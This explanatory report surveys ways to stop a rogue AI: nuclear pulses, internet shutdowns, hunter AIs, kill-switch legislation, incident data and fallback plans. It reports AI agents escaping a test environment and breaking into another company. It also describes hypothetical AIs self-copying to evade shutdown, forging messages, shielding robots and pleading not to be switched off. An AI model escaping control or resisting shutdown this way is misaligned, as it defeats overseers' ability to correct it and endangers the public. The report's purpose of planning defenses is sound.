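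A building that keeps out the field may still let in voltage that power lines pick up outside. EPRI tested the two effects separately. Equipment withstood the field better than the researchers had expected, but it failed at lower voltages than expected when they injected a pulse through its cables. In their models, the cables also picked up more voltage than expected. A data center could be vulnerable in the same way. Its owner can reduce the danger with surge suppressors on the power lines and optical fiber for data, since glass does not conduct electricity.

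The pulse might also stop a data center by blacking out the grid. Big data centers have backup generators, so they would keep running until the fuel ran out, unless the pulse damaged the generators too. In the meantime, people would be without power.

#### A hundred and fifty explosions for a tenth of the land

Vermeer's second assumption is that there are enough suitable weapons. An explosion 75 kilometers up exposes everything within its line of sight, a circle with a radius of about 970 kilometers. But the field exceeds three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Iceland. The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometers, so Vermeer estimates that covering it would take 50 to 100 explosions. A tenth of the world's land would take about 150, and all of it about 1,500.

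A bigger bomb or a higher explosion would not solve this problem. The peak field depends little on a weapon's total power, and the strongest fields come from explosions less than 100 kilometers up. A higher explosion exposes more ground but produces a weaker pulse. Earth's magnetic field also leaves a spot near the center of the exposed area where there is almost no pulse. In the Northern Hemisphere, this spot lies north of the point below the explosion, so a data center there could escape damage from a bomb that went off almost overhead.

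The United States has several thousand nuclear warheads, so finding 150 is possible, but they would need suitable designs and missiles able to deliver them to the right heights. The explosions also couldn't all happen at once, because each one ionizes the air, which weakens the next pulse until the air recovers. Vermeer says the necessary delay is unknown. An AI that survived the first explosions could use the delay to move copies of itself elsewhere or switch off equipment it wanted to protect.

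If people knew which data centers the AI was using, they would need far fewer nuclear weapons. Vermeer says they should instead cut the power to those data centers or the surrounding region. Someone would still have to deal with the backup generators, and robots would run until their batteries ran out, but people could reverse the shutdown the same day.

#### Who would be worse off afterwards

The third assumption, which may be the hardest to satisfy, is that the attack would harm the AI more than it would harm humanity's ability to fight back. Vermeer notes that the AI might have shielded robots that the pulse barely affects, or might restore itself from backups, while people would have lost the computers, telephones and electricity they need to respond.

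A robot is easier to shield from an electromagnetic pulse than a country is. Half a meter of unprotected wire in a robot's arm would pick up 25,000 volts at the pulse's strongest point, but a metal enclosure that cut the field to a thousandth of its strength would reduce this to 25 volts. An AI that expected the attack could put its most important robots and a few computers in such enclosures. People couldn't do the same for a power grid, or for every water pump and hospital in a country.

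The robots would eventually need electricity and spare parts, and a ruined grid would make both scarce. This might badly harm an AI that depended on human technicians to run its power stations, but people could threaten such an AI less drastically, for instance by refusing to do the work. Vermeer considers a nuclear pulse only for an AI that has learned to do without people, which is also the kind most likely to recover from one.

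His fourth assumption is that no nuclear power would strike back. Other governments would see American missiles launching and nuclear weapons exploding over or near their territory, which Vermeer says would look exactly like a preemptive attack. The United States could try to warn them and explain, but they would have to believe it within minutes, perhaps while an AI was able to forge messages. If the United States waited for their agreement, it would lose the speed and independence that made a pulse attractive.

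Vermeer concludes that all four assumptions are very unlikely to be true at once, especially for a worldwide attack. Even a pulse that destroyed every data center on the planet could start a nuclear war, so the case against using one does not depend on knowing exactly how many chips would survive.

### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would leave the machines intact but stop them from communicating. It would be meant to prevent a rogue AI from copying itself to new computers and coordinating its existing copies. Vermeer discusses three ways to do this, and people could try all of them together.

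One way to shut down the internet is to interfere with the system that finds routes for data. The internet consists of about 200,000 separate networks, which use the *border gateway protocol* (BGP) to exchange information with their neighbors about which addresses they can reach. A small group of very large companies, the Tier 1 providers, connects the rest. If all these providers withdrew their routes at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. They could also refuse new connections and ignore their neighbors' attempts to withdraw old routes, which would prolong the confusion. Something like this happened by accident during a major outage in 2020.

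The American government would need control of nearly all these companies at the same time, and most of them are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems would detect the change and might automatically undo it. A newer security system for routes depends on digital certificates from five regional organizations, so someone who captured their keys could do a lot of damage, but few networks use it yet. As more networks adopt it to protect themselves from attackers, a deliberate shutdown will also become easier.

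The second way is to disable the *domain name system* (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. The system has 13 root servers at the top, with nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Twelve organizations run them. Vermeer considers this the more manageable option because nine of the organizations have their headquarters in the United States and the other three are in friendly countries (Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan).

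Shutting down the root servers is also the option an AI could most easily get around. People need names because they can't remember strings of numbers, but a program can store the numbers and use them directly. Other computers also keep copies of recent answers from the root servers, so most lookups wouldn't fail until about a day later. The shutdown would then affect nearly every human user, but perhaps not the AI.

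The third way is to disconnect the cables. The Internet Society counts more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet, and over 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. These cables reportedly carry more than 99 percent of internet traffic between continents. Traffic is very unevenly distributed, and a 2016 estimate was that 50 to 70 percent of it passed through data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. Satellites, connections within countries, and big technology companies' private cables would remain. An AI can do a great deal of harm over a slow connection, because short commands need little bandwidth.

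Even a complete internet shutdown would only contain the AI. Every copy would keep running on the computer it had reached, and people would have to find and delete these copies without using the internet to coordinate. Meanwhile, factories, banks, traffic systems and emergency services would be seriously disrupted.

Shutting down the internet could also stop the wrong robots. A robot that needs regular permission from a server would stop when the internet did, and most robots with such a safeguard would presumably be well behaved. A rogue robot that had removed the safeguard would keep running, and people could no longer send it a stop signal.

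### Sending one AI against another

Vermeer's third option is to release software that competes with the rogue AI or hunts it down. He describes two kinds, both narrow tools with little or no freedom to pursue goals of their own.

"Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power on useless calculations, leaving the rogue AI less and less capacity for its own work. The vermin wouldn't have to understand the AI or even recognize it, but they would have to break into computers, including ones the AI was defending, and change themselves quickly enough to avoid being wiped out. They would also slow down every other program on those computers, including programs run by hospitals.

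Vermeer would ideally give the vermin a kill switch so that people could get rid of them after the crisis. He points out that the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it. The switch could also fail if the vermin evolve as they copy themselves, because some copies may lose it by chance and will survive when somebody presses it.

A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. This would be more precise than shutting down a whole area, and it resembles Yann LeCun's suggestion that people could build a specialized machine to defeat a dangerous one. The hunter would have to be good enough at breaking into computers to beat a capable opponent that was adapting to it, while staying under human control. Vermeer suspects that it may not be possible to have both. A hunter that needs permission for each step could lose to an opponent that doesn't, but without such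 limits it might become a second rogue AI.

The hunter's one real advantage would be easier access to computing power. People could give it whole data centers, while a rogue AI may have to break into many scattered devices. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions needed to keep the hunter under control. The advantage would be greatest early on and would disappear if the rogue AI took over large data centers. Any such plan also depends on the hunter not siding with the rogue AI, which people would have little chance to test beforehand.

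Vermeer rates AI tools as more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but calls them highly speculative. He suggests using the methods in layers, with AI tools to attack the rogue system, an internet shutdown to stop it from spreading again, and a nuclear pulse as the last resort. The order matters because an AI tool that travels over the internet can't reach new machines once the internet is down.

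Overall, he concludes that present technical tools probably can't deal with a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. He recommends researching better tools, planning with other countries before a crisis, and above all preventing one. The paper is a preliminary study of three options and includes no experiments, so it does not prove that nothing would work. He deliberately left out local measures, some of which are much more developed.

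### Microwaves against drones

High-power microwave weapons damage electronics in much the same way as a nuclear pulse, by creating unwanted voltages in a device's wires. They send a beam from an antenna on the ground or on a truck, so they can spare most electronics outside the beam. Armies want them mainly for stopping swarms of cheap drones, which would soon use up a supply of expensive missiles. Unlike a radio jammer, they can also stop a drone that flies itself without receiving radio signals.

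In April 2025 the UK's Ministry of Defence announced that British soldiers had brought down drones with a truck-mounted weapon of this type. It said the weapon had a range of up to 1 kilometer and had defeated more than 100 drones over all its trials. The ministry had a reason to present the project well because it had paid for it, though as a customer it had less reason than the seller. That August the American manufacturer Epirus said its Leonidas weapon had knocked out 49 drones with one pulse at a demonstration in Indiana.

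These results are useful for an airport or a military base, but they don't apply to a worldwide shutdown. Vermeer excluded microwave weapons because they would be difficult to use on that scale. A weapon with a range of 1 kilometer can cover about 3 square kilometers. It would take about 32,000 of them to cover the area that one nuclear explosion exposes to a strong field, and about 48 million to cover all the world's land. A longer range requires far more power, because the field weakens in proportion to the distance. Reaching 10 kilometers with the same effect takes 100 times the power, and hills and buildings still get in the way.

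Drones are also unusually easy targets. They have to be light, so they can't carry much shielding, and they fall if their electronics fail even briefly. A robot on the ground can carry a heavier metal case, hide behind a wall, or restart. Police facing a single dangerous robot in an open street might well find a microwave weapon useful, but they would have to keep the beam away from people with pacemakers and from any drone flying over a crowd.

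## Who would order a shutdown, and whether it would come in time

Every way of stopping a machine except the kill chip needs a person to decide to use it. Some people hesitate to switch off even a small robot that can't hurt them. It may also be unclear who has the authority to stop a large AI system, and officials may learn of the danger only after much of the damage has happened.

### People who left the robot on

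In *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!* (2007), Christoph Bartneck and three colleagues had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind with the iCat, a talking tabletop robot with a cat's face. The robot gave some people clever advice and others stupid advice, and its manner was either agreeable or disagreeable. The participants then had to switch it off while it begged to stay on. They took about three times as long to switch off the clever, agreeable robot as the stupid, disagreeable one.

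In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018), Aike Horstmann and five colleagues had 85 people plan a week's schedule and answer questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The experimenter then said they could switch it off if they liked. For 43 people, the robot pleaded to stay on and said it was scared of the dark. Thirteen of the 43, or 30 percent, left it on. The other 30 switched it off but took about twice as long on average as people whose robot didn't object. With so few participants, the true share of people who would leave it on could plausibly be from 19 to 45 percent.

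Some of those who refused felt sorry for the robot, and others did not want to act against its will. The robot had chatted in a friendly way with some participants and kept strictly to the task with others. People hesitated longest when a robot that had kept to the task objected. Horstmann's group suspected that an emotional plea confused people who had thought the robot was just a machine. If so, making robots less sociable would not necessarily make them easier to switch off.

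Neither experiment shows what people would do with a dangerous robot. Leaving Nao on had no bad consequences, and nobody gave the participants a reason to turn it off. Most people would probably be less patient with a robot that had just injured someone. But a capable AI system could give a better reason to leave it on than fear of the dark. It might claim, truly or falsely, that patients would die if it stopped.

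People can also fail to stop a machine that does not resist being stopped. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a subway station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. In *The Law of Stop*, law professor Perez (2026) describes how riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Perez notes that some riders were willing to help but did not use the button, although the danger was visible and anyone was allowed to press it.

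### The AI Kill Switch Act

Normally, only the company that runs a frontier model can shut it down, so a government that wants a shutdown has to order the company to do it. U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on July 23, 2026, that would create the power to issue such an order. The bill followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

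The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would require companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from processing requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that look dangerous, and shut the whole system down. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out any order itself, and the government would not be able to shut a system down directly.

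The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. A company has to comply if it offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. It might need to, because a company that released its first model this year would have no revenue from it last year and so would not have to comply, however dangerous the model was.

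The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill recognizes four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
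- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting hold of its own model files without permission.

Only the second kind requires anyone to be hurt first, so officials could sometimes act before a disaster. But they would have to know about the concealment or the unintended goal, and the company is the most likely to find out.

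The Secretary would issue the order through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider graduated steps, such as slowing the system down, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, shutting it down, or moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether any of these steps could disrupt critical infrastructure.

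The bill sets these time limits:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The company reports an incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| The Secretary decides whether to issue an order | None |
| The company preserves the model and its records, notifies users and confirms that it has obeyed | As soon as practicable |
| The company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| The Secretary answers | 5 days, after which silence counts as a refusal |
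| The company goes to a federal appeals court | 60 days after the order |

A company can't keep a dangerous system running just by asking the Secretary to reconsider, because the request does not suspend the order. The process is weakest at the start, when the government might hear nothing from the company for 15 days. In that time, an agent that takes one action a second would take nearly 1.3 million actions.

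Companies that broke the rules could face fines of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The larger fine would hurt a company that only just met the revenue threshold, since each day's fine would equal about 15 days of its revenue. But a company that made $50 billion a year from its model would take in about $137 million a day, and might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to shut down. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to intervene.

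The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the incident, but it is uncertain whether the bill would have applied to it. The bill counts only incidents that occur outside structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this one began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Lieu could reply that the agents were no longer in a controlled environment once they had broken out. Even then, the bill would apply only to systems that a company makes available to others, and a model can escape before its release.

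On November 26, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it, though he would then be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House his party controls.

### Older and rival proposals

An annex to the European Parliament's February 2017 resolution on robotics advised designers to build obvious kill switches into robots. The resolution had no legal force and mainly asked the European Commission to propose legislation.

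The EU's AI Act of 2024, which is binding, requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt in a safe state, but Perez notes that no public authority has the power to press that button. The Commission can separately require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

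In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of very large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it applied only to the most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller ones did the harm.

Two years later, Newsom took up the idea himself in an executive order signed on September 18, 2026. The order asked state agencies to report by November 16 on whether a kill switch was feasible but did not require one, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Some headlines mistook it for a mandate. The order also asked experts to consider having an independent organization check repeatedly that the switch works, as Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances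 AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports. Repeated checks matter because a company that never tests its shutdown procedure may not know that it has stopped working.

The resulting report recommends that the state have the power to halt a model immediately if officials have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger has passed. The developer could challenge the order in court, but it would apply in the meantime. California's proposal would let officials act on a threat, while the federal bill requires them to find that an incident has already occurred.

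The panel also wants companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. None of this is law. California's legislators could propose bills from December 7, and Newsom's successor takes office in January.

In the US Senate, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would let the companies decide whether to use the switch. On September 16 he asked the Senate to fast-track the bill, which requires every senator's consent. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Paul feared that the requirement would extend to search engines and the software doctors use for prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the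 subject, but Kennedy rejected the idea as a further delay. Kennedy can still seek an ordinary vote, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found that none of the Senate's competing AI bills had a date for one.

President Donald Trump opposes new restrictions. In September he wrote that the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies and that guardrails could make the United States lose its lead over China, according to NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026). Perez's survey of AI rules shows that the voluntary accord AI companies later signed at the White House does not provide for stopping a system. A president who opposed a kill switch law could veto it. If it took effect anyway, his Secretary of Homeland Security would be the one who had to use the switch.

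### An order that came in three days

The Trump administration has already forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told the company to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5, released to the public three days earlier, and from the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1.

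The episode supports both sides of the argument about shutdown powers. It is evidence against the view that officials could never act in time, because it shows that a government can stop a model quickly when it wants to and the company cooperates. Anthropic's deadline was 90 minutes, according to an Axios article that Perez cites.

The government used an export law for a purpose it did not fit, so Americans lost access under an order aimed at foreigners. The government cited a method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards but published no specific national security finding. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models could do the same things. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process based on technical facts.

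Lieu and Moran's bill would provide some of that process by listing the grounds for an order and letting a company appeal. Its supporters point out that no federal law requires developers to be able to shut their models down. In a press release, Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported such a requirement, though a politician's office is likely to choose a favorable poll. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the ability to shut down a model to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster.

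Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks officials would be "very unlikely" to use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack and more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to do only what the law requires and then stop competing on safety, which would leave the public with a "false baseline of safety."

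Thierer's first point is convincing for attacks that last minutes, but less so for a system that causes trouble for weeks. A law that requires companies to build the switch would also help even if the government never ordered anyone to use it. The danger of misuse is harder to dismiss, because a government could threaten to shut down the AI system of a company that had offended it, and the company would have to obey while it appealed. A requirement to publish the evidence soon after each order would make such misuse harder, but the bill provides only for a report to Congress, with no deadline.

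Any safety device can create a false sense of security, but people don't usually give up smoke detectors for that reason. The objection is stronger if the switch covers only part of the danger. A law of this kind does little about copies of open-weight models on other people's computers, and voters who hear that AI now has a kill switch may not realize that.

### What has stopped harmful AI systems so far

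Perez studied how often anyone stops an AI system that is doing harm. He took his cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms, and left out those in which AI was only incidental. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80 percent, nothing interrupted the system. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a California shopping mall collided with a small child and continued its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez did not count this as a stop because the harm was already over.

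He also asked what would have made a stop possible in those 972 incidents.

| Why nothing stopped the system | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | 35% |
| The technology existed, but nobody had the authority to require its use | 506 | 52% |
| Someone would first have had to develop the technology | 126 | 13% |

In four-fifths of the 632 incidents where no stop was available, the missing part was legal or institutional. One example is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will commit more crimes. American courts kept using it for years after critics had documented its errors, because no institution had the job of reviewing or suspending it.

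The 340 unused stops suggest that a new legal power would not be enough by itself, since in more than a third of the cases somebody could have acted and didn't.

The pattern reverses for robots and AI agents. Perez classed 35 of the 632 incidents as involving systems that pursued a goal over several steps with little supervision, and the missing part was technical in 30 of them. It was also technical in 51 of the 64 incidents that caused physical harm. A law requiring a company to use a switch can't supply a sensor that recognizes a child in a robot's path. Only two of all 1,213 incidents involved a system that seemed to resist being stopped. One was a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer.

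The reliability of these figures depends partly on how Perez classified the incidents. He had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify every incident without seeing each other's answers. They agreed in about 80 percent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 percent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez settled the disagreements by rules he had fixed in advance, and decided the cases involving agents or physical harm himself. When he checked 24 difficult cases on which the models agreed, he changed the answer in 5.

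The split between legal and technical gaps is the least certain result. Perez has no measure of how well the two models agreed on it, and he classed harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap by rule. Someone who thinks that screening out deepfakes is mainly an unsolved technical problem would count many cases as technical gaps instead. The 80 percent figure is more certain, but it comes from a database of things that went wrong, which probably leaves out cases where an engineer switched off a faulty system before it hurt anyone.

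Institutions usually did the stopping. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 of the 241 cases, government agencies intervened in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. An automatic cutoff inside the system stopped it in only 32. Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. Only three of these, in the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, are about halting a system already running.

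### Rehearsing a robot insurgency

A government with clear powers would still have to work out what was attacking it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of an exercise that RAND researchers ran four times in 2025 to see how American officials might cope. In each two-hour run, a facilitator led a discussion among 11 to 14 participants, who played the president's most senior national security advisers. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest.

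At the start of the scenario, a huge cyberattack has struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

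In the first half, the players' plans depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | What players thought the response would require |
|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war and moving to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Building a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI agent | Working quickly with China to lock down networks and keep the agent from spreading |

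The players considered these responses incompatible. If they mobilized against China and the attacker turned out to be an AI agent, they would have antagonized the country whose help they most needed. They therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever the attacker was, such as better defenses for critical infrastructure, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots.

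A shutdown was one of the players' first ideas, but in every run they questioned whether the United States could carry out a broad one. They did not know which machines were vulnerable or how to single them out. Many robots might come from foreign manufacturers, whose cooperation the government would need. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into such machines, since an attacker who controlled the software could disable any other kind. By the second half, many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far.

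The exercise shows that experienced people, given the same facts, found no good response while they didn't know who the attacker was. It can't show how long real officials would take, because RAND's designers wrote the week-long wait for the answer into the scenario. Four groups of volunteers, many of whom work on AI policy, are also a small and unusual sample.

In the real break-in at Hugging Face, the company detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act has to go to a particular company, so the government could not have issued one until somebody knew whose agents they were.

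Players in two of the runs also worried about what the public would do. Some wanted civilians to help by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others thought this could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. The players did not reach agreement in either run.

### When stopping costs too much

The players expected their emergency measures to have serious side effects on the economy and society, but they had no estimate of their size. The more work people have handed over to a system, the more they lose by switching it off, so they will want to be more certain before they do it.

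Suppose that shutting down a system would prevent $1 billion in damage if the system is dangerous and achieve nothing if it is not. Officials who care only about the average outcome should shut it down once the probability of danger exceeds the cost of the shutdown divided by $1 billion. Suppose also that they initially put the probability of danger at 1 in 1,000, and that each hour of evidence doubles the odds.

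| Cost of the shutdown | Probability of danger needed | Hours until officials act |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | 3.3 |
| $100 million | 10% | 6.8 |
| $500 million | 50% | 10.0 |
| $900 million | 90% | 13.1 |
| More than $1 billion | Impossible | Never |

Officials in the last row would leave the system on even if they were certain it was dangerous, and by this calculation they would be right. The switch is the same in the first row and the last. In reality the damage might grow every hour, which would be a reason to act sooner, but officials would have to realize it was growing.

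The example also treats all losses alike, whoever suffers them. A company that shuts down its own product loses revenue immediately and may face angry customers, while strangers would have suffered much of the damage it prevents, so it will tend to wait too long. An official has a similar problem, because if a shutdown closes hospitals for a day and prevents a disaster, the public sees only the closed hospitals.

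Regulators do sometimes order expensive shutdowns. In March 2019, after two fatal crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded every Boeing 737 MAX in the country on preliminary evidence. Airlines lost a great deal of money, but could put many passengers on other planes. A country whose hospitals, banks and power stations all ran on the same AI model would have no comparable substitute.

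Anthropic's models were much easier to withdraw. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few people could have come to depend on it. A shutdown is least disruptive just after a system's release, but that is also when people know the least about its dangers. By the time they know more, the system may be running payrolls and scheduling operations. In the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people would come to depend on AI throughout the economy at once.

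Moving services to a backup or an earlier version, as Lieu and Moran's bill suggests, would reduce the cost of a shutdown. In the example, a backup that cut the cost from $500 million to $100 million would let officials act about three hours sooner. But someone has to pay to keep the backup working while nobody needs it, and an earlier version of the same model may share the fault that prompted the shutdown.

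## Fallback plans for the case in which shutdown fails

A backup that keeps hospitals and banks running makes a shutdown easier to order. People would need the same backup if the shutdown failed, or if it worked and left them without machines they relied on. Some writers therefore want societies to remain able to function without AI, and others want governments to agree beforehand on what to do in a crisis. More radical proposals are to join the machines or to accept that they will replace us.

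### Living without the machines

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for RAND, starts with accidents much smaller than a takeover. Jackson expects AI to keep causing damage, because companies are adding unpredictable software to systems so complicated that nobody can foresee every way they might fail. He advises the operators of essential services to keep the ability to run them without AI, by hand or on older equipment. He also advises anyone who lets an AI agent manage their money to keep a second account that the agent can't reach, so that they can still pay their bills if it empties the first.

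Manual operation has worked in a real emergency. In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Technicians drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them.

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 was much more expensive. The security company sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers and kept them from restarting, so technicians had to repair them manually. Some airline staff in India wrote boarding passes by hand. Delta Air Lines needed people to help match crews to flights, canceled about 7,000 flights in five days and put its losses at about $500 million. Jackson cites estimates of more than $5 billion for American companies and about $13 billion worldwide.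 Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, which puts the estimated worldwide cost at about $1,500 per affected computer.

Manual work is usually slower, and the backlog can outlast the failure. Suppose a hospital group normally sees 1,000 patients a day and loses its computers for three days. If staff can see 400 patients a day with paper records, 1,800 people are still waiting when the computers return. How quickly the hospitals catch up depends on their spare capacity.

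| Patients a day after the repair | Days to catch up if staff saw 400 a day by hand | Days to catch up if they saw 700 a day by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1,050 | 36 | 18 |
| 1,100 | 18 | 9 |
| 1,200 | 9 | 4.5 |

A hospital that runs at full capacity every day cannot clear a backlog. Owners under pressure to cut costs tend to remove spare capacity because it looks like waste until something fails. Households can hold some of the reserve. In 2025 the Dutch central bank advised people to keep €70 in cash for each adult and €30 for each child, to cover about three days without electronic payments.

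Jackson argues that such precautions can also pay for themselves. He compares a country that develops advanced AI first with a rival that gets it later but loses 5 percent less to accidents. Suppose both gain $100 billion a year from AI, but accidents cost the leader $98 billion a year and the rival $93.1 billion. The leader then keeps $2 billion a year and the rival keeps $6.9 billion. Even if the rival starts ten years later, its total net gain overtakes the leader's about four years after that.

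This result depends on accidents wiping out nearly all the benefits of AI. If accidents cost the leader only $20 billion a year, a 5 percent saving is worth $1 billion, and the rival needs 800 years to catch up. Jackson acknowledges that resilience matters less when AI causes little damage. He also points out that a company may not protect itself if a careless supplier or customer could still cause it to fail, so governments may have to coordinate protection.

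A second RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), is about surviving the arrival of AGI, perhaps in a rival country. Frelinger and Mueller worry that states will race recklessly if they expect whoever builds AGI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against other countries' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The idea comes from the Cold War, when a country whose nuclear forces could ride out a first strike did not have to fire at the first warning. Similarly, a country that could cope with a rival's AGI would have less reason to attack before the rival finished it.

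Preparing to withstand a rival's AI can conflict with preparing to do without one's own. Spare data centers and backup generators protect an AI industry from foreign attack, but they would also help a rogue AI inside it survive a power cut. The owners would need a reliable way to turn off these backups as well.

Unlike most responses to an attack, a fallback is useful even if nobody knows who is responsible. The officials in RAND's robot exercise were stuck because the right way to respond to China would have been wrong for a rogue AI. A hospital that can work on paper helps in either case.

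But the plan assumes that the machines leave people alone. The plan would help if they broke down, left or stopped serving, as in Forster's story, but it would not stop them from taking the electricity, the land or the hospital itself. It also requires enough people to keep the necessary skills, which they lose without practice. The US Naval Academy dropped its training in navigation by the stars when satellites seemed to make it unnecessary, then brought it back in 2015, partly for fear of cyberattacks. The academy could still find people who knew how to teach it, but a country that had let machines run its power stations for 50 years might find nobody who could teach people to run them.

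### A crisis plan agreed in advance

Smith and colleagues report that participants in the robot exercise wanted a detailed response plan before the crisis hit. Such a plan could save the hours people would otherwise spend deciding who is in charge, but only if they notice a loss of control while they can still communicate and act.

The company running the AI system would probably be the first to notice, and some existing rules cover whom it must tell. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days for reporting a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious security breach, including a model copying itself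 to an outside computer. These deadlines, like the one in the federal bill, are far too long for a fast agent.

Companies might also hide or miss an incident. Jackson suggests a public reporting line like the one the United States set up for suspicions of terrorism. He also suggests that companies sharing a data center warn each other, because one customer's misbehaving AI may affect the others.

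After the first alarm, a sensible plan would cut the suspect system's connections, then save its records and revoke its passwords, and only then shut it down, because shutting it down first could erase evidence of where its copies had gone. If the system was about to hurt someone, the company would shut it down immediately. The company would also have to warn everyone whose systems the AI had reached that their backups might contain a copy, before they used those backups to restore their computers.

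Local officials may not be able to shut down a data center in an emergency. Firefighters can have the power cut to a burning building, but Jackson notes that cutting off a data center because an AI agent there may be disrupting the water supply would be much more complicated. Officials might lack the authority, and the same building could be hosting a hospital's records. He warns that unless officials prepare with local AI companies beforehand, they might be unable to work out what to shut down in time. He therefore wants data centers to develop ways to stop one customer's system without stopping the others.

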